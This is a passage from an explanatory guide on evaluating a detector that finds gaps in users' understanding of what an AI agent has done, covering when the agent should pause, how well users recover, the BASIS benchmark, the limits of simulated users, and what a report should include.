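| Never | $10,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Only after a flag | $5,955 | $1,005 | $2,820 |
| Every time | $6,000 | $2,400 | $3,600 |

The two right-hand columns show how a test can mislead a designer. For refundable tickets, the company is clearly better off with the detector if gaps occur in 20 per cent of segments, as in the test, but would do slightly better without it if they occur in only 5 per cent.

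For the non-refundable ticket, pausing after a flag costs almost the same as pausing every time. A segment without a flag still has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a gap, just below the 1.7 per cent above which a pause before this purchase is worthwhile. For a more expensive ticket, the agent should pause whether or not the detector flags the segment. The calculation assumes that users are equally attentive however often the agent stops them. If pausing every time tired users and prevented only half of the losses, it would cost $7,000, and the detector would be well worth having.

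The best threshold also depends on the size of the loss. The stricter setting, with 5 per cent false alarms, lowers the cost for refundable tickets to about $870, which is less than the cost of never pausing. For non-refundable tickets it raises the cost to about $7,450, because the detector misses more of the expensive mistakes. An agent that handles both should use a different threshold for each.

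### Scoring the pause and the recovery

Testers should score the decision to pause separately from detection. An agent can correctly detect a gap in the user's understanding but interrupt unnecessarily over an editable draft. An agent with a poor detector can still pause correctly if, for example, it always stops before deleting an archive. To score these decisions fairly, testers should compare each one with what the pause rule would recommend given the segment's possible loss, and report unnecessary and missing pauses separately.

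The last thing to test is whether the user understands after the agent responds. Comparing the response with no response isn't enough, because the agent merely stopping may prompt people to check the receipt. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) designed three kinds of feedback to examine simulated students, and these would also suit this test. Targeted feedback addresses the student's misconception, misaligned feedback addresses a different but plausible one, and generic feedback only points out that the answer is wrong.

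Suppose testers show the hidden purchase to 200 people and randomly give 50 of them each of the following responses:

| Response | Example | Users who then know about the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent waits | 10 of 50 |
| Generic | "Please check that you're happy with everything so far" | 20 of 50 |
| Misaligned | "Remember that holds lapse after 24 hours" | 20 of 50 |
| Targeted | "I've already bought the Friday trip" | 40 of 50 |

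In this invented example, the targeted explanation raises understanding by 60 percentage points compared with no response. Any interruption would have produced 20 of those points, so the explanation's content accounts for the other 40. If all three messages had done equally well, the designer could save effort by using the generic one.

As with teach-back, the question after a targeted message should make users apply the fact, not repeat it. Testers should also give the message to people who already understood the fact, because an unnecessary correction can make them doubt something true. A second question a day later would show whether the correction lasted. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend testing recovery from misunderstanding over time and with different people, and warn that a successful task can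 hide lasting misconceptions.

### BASIS and requests that rest on a false belief

Many detectors will use a language model to judge whether a request rests on a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this and whether they act on that judgment. In one example, a user sees an error about a missing Python package and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so an agent that follows the request will leave the error in place.

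The benchmark has 390 cases from software engineering, personal preferences, culture and education. For each case, a language model used existing test material to write what the user sees, believes and asks for, and ten turns of earlier interaction. The model under test does not receive the description of the user's belief.

Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model for help. In one, the model received the request, with no mention of beliefs, and proposed a solution. They used a separate call to ask it what the user believed. In the other, they used a single prompt to have the model infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded every answer against a checklist. Its grades agreed closely with human experts' grades on 300 sampled answers.

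The table shows the four strongest of the six models. Each figure is the average of the four subject areas, out of 100.

| Model | Belief, when asked separately | Solution, with no prompt about beliefs | Solution, when told to use beliefs | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
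| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

All four models produced better solutions when the prompt told them to consider the user's beliefs, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13 points. More reasoning in general doesn't explain the gain, because the same model scored only 26.0 when told to think step by step. An agent can therefore fail to work out what a user believes even when it is able to. The difference between the belief column and the next one doesn't show the same thing, because those scores come from different checklists and a good solution also takes technical knowledge.

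The designer of a travel agent could apply this by having the agent write down what the user seems to believe before each purchase. The guess has to be accurate, though, because models' average solution scores fell when Ruan and colleagues gave them the belief and background of a user from an unrelated case.

The histories helped even more than the prompt, and most of the improvement came within the first few turns. But the study tested histories only together with the instruction to use beliefs, so it's unknown how well the models would do with a history and no such instruction. The study also left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were already available, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do. Qwen3.8-27B graded all the models' answers, including its own.

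The main limitation of BASIS for evaluating a detector is that every case contains a mismatch, so it can't measure false alarms. A model that treated every request as mistaken would not be penalized for doing so. The cases mostly concern false beliefs about the world, such as why a program fails, rather than about what the agent has done. The most serious limitation overall is that there is no live user. The earlier turns are fixed text and the test ends with the model's answer, so nobody finds out whether the user would have understood the correction, rejected it or come away with a new misunderstanding.

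Ruan and colleagues also had software experts read 100 real coding sessions, each with more than eight turns. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The agent recognised the flaw and dealt with it in nine of these sessions and followed the instruction literally in 22. In the other 16, it asked for clarification without questioning the user's mistaken view of the problem.

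These figures come from real users, but 47 per cent is not the base rate that a designer needs. The researchers chose long sessions, which may contain more problems than short ones. Also, only 23 of the 47 instructions contained something incorrect. The other 24 were incomplete, and a user can leave something out without believing anything false.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the user,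 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

When simulating users, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its messages, about twice the human rate of 7.3 per cent. A model trained to imitate users did so in 3 per cent. If a designer sets a detector's threshold using GPT-4o's messages, the detector will require signs of doubt that real users rarely give.

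The choice of simulator also changes the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. They also compared simulated customers with real ones in four countries. For people in the United States, the simulation made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and moderately hard ones look easier. Its predictions were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A detector that reads users' wording could have a similar bias, so testers should compare its false alarms across groups of speakers.

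Neither study measured what the users believed. The closest evidence on simulated confusion comes from education research in which models play pupils who misunderstand something, and most of that evidence is discouraging.

Do and colleagues told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer. They then measured how often each model switched to the right answer after each kind of feedback. If F is that share, their Selective Flip Score is

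F(targeted) − ½ × [F(misaligned) + F(generic)].

A student who changes their mind only when the feedback addresses their misconception scores close to 1. On arithmetic problems, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 0.02 because it switched its answer after 96 per cent of targeted messages, 94 per cent of misaligned ones and 93 per cent of generic ones. It apparently solved the problem again whenever a message hinted at a mistake. In a test of the travel agent, a simulated user like this would "recover" after almost any message, so even a useless explanation would appear highly effective.

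The role was harder to play because the models were given the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. When Do and colleagues had the models first explain the wrong answer in the student's voice, several gave convincing explanations but abandoned them just as readily. Training helped considerably, raising one small model's score by more than 0.5. But the researchers did not give the same feedback to real students, who may not be perfectly selective either. A student told that an answer is wrong might well find the right one unaided.

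Simulated users also perform too well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with 1,198 real ones on reading tests. The real pupils got 69 per cent of the answers right, while six models playing a ten- or eleven-year-old got between 96 and 99 per cent. Limiting the simulator to four facts from each text brought the best model's average to within about 3 points of the real pupils' average. But the correlation between question difficulty for its simulated pupils and for real ones was still only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

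Balog and Bakken also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched. They learned almost nothing from this about which questions real pupils find difficult. A tester who makes 20 per cent of simulated travellers "confused" would have the same problem, because the right number of users would be confused, but possibly about the wrong things.

Individual mistakes are even harder to reproduce. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the student's next message in real tutoring conversations. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same one 2 per cent of the time. The best model trained on real conversations did so 8 per cent of the time.

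Testers can't rely on a quick check of a simulator. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) replayed moments when a simulated pupil had shown knowledge it was not supposed to have. In the subtraction task, the original model made the same kind of slip 62 per cent of the time when it saw only the teacher's question, and 70 to 90 per cent of the time when it also saw the conversation. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose conversations that contained such slips. They still suggest that a simulator can pass a single question and fail during a long task.

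Some recent work on simulating users is encouraging. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models not yet trained as assistants reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulator that writes more like a real user, with typing errors and incomplete requests. But it is easier to make a simulator sound confused than to give it a stable false belief. *StudentSim* (2026) trains simulators on individual learners' records, but it leaves to future controlled studies the comparison with how real students behave after guidance.

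Simulated users are still useful for finding faults cheaply. A developer can run thousands of them and find that the agent crashes when a hold lapses, or that it never pauses before a particular kind of payment. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard cases. For a detector of comprehension gaps, the sensitivity and recovery figures should come from tests with people, because simulated users' unrealistic confusion distorts these results most.

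### How an evaluation can mislead

Even with real users, a test can produce good numbers for a bad system. The table gives five common faults.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same question measures the gap and corrects it | Users do well afterwards even when the agent explains nothing | Measure detection and recovery in separate groups, and use a new question after the explanation |
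| Satisfaction stands in for understanding | Ratings rise while answers about the task stay the same | Score answers against the records and report ratings separately |
| The agent pauses at everything | It catches every gap but stops just as often in the controls | Include segments without gaps and charge for every pause |
| Users learn the questions | Answers improve during the session in the controls too, or users open the receipt just before a question | Vary the facts and the timing, ask equally often when nothing has changed, and check the first answers separately |
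| Repeated answers from one person count as independent | A few people supply most of the data, and the margins of error look surprisingly small | Report the number of people and use a statistical method that allows for repeated answers |

Satisfaction can mislead in either direction. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. The researchers mainly blame the check, which accepts only one final state of the database and can reject a good solution. But some of those customers may have believed that a change had gone through when it hadn't. Asking them about the state of the order could separate the two explanations, which a rating can't do.

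The error from repeated answers can be large. If each person supplies m answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the number of independent answers they are worth is roughly

total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Suppose 20 people each complete ten segments, and the correlation between answers from the same person, ρ, is 0.3 because some people are more attentive than others. Their 200 answers give about as much information as 200 / 3.7, or 54, independent answers. Recruiting 100 people for two segments each would raise that to about 154, and would give users less time to learn the questions. Seshadri and colleagues, whose participants each did four tasks, used generalised estimating equations, a standard method for data with repeated observations of the same person.

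### The minimum to publish

Readers can judge a detector only if they can recalculate its results for their own product, where gaps may be rarer and mistakes more expensive. A report on a detector should therefore include at least:

- the number of people and segments, how many divergences the testers planted, and how many gaps the questions revealed in the planted segments and in each kind of control;
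- all four counts from the detection table, the threshold, and margins of error that allow for repeated answers;
- the estimated share of segments with a gap in ordinary use, where that estimate comes from, and the precision it implies;
- the delay, and the share of all gaps that the detector found before the next irreversible step;
- how often the agent paused with and without a gap, for small and large losses, and how often nobody answered;
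- the share of users who understood after each kind of response, including no response, and how many people the explanation confused;
- how many people skipped questions or dropped out;
- results from simulated users, if any, separately from those of real ones, with the name and version of every model involved.
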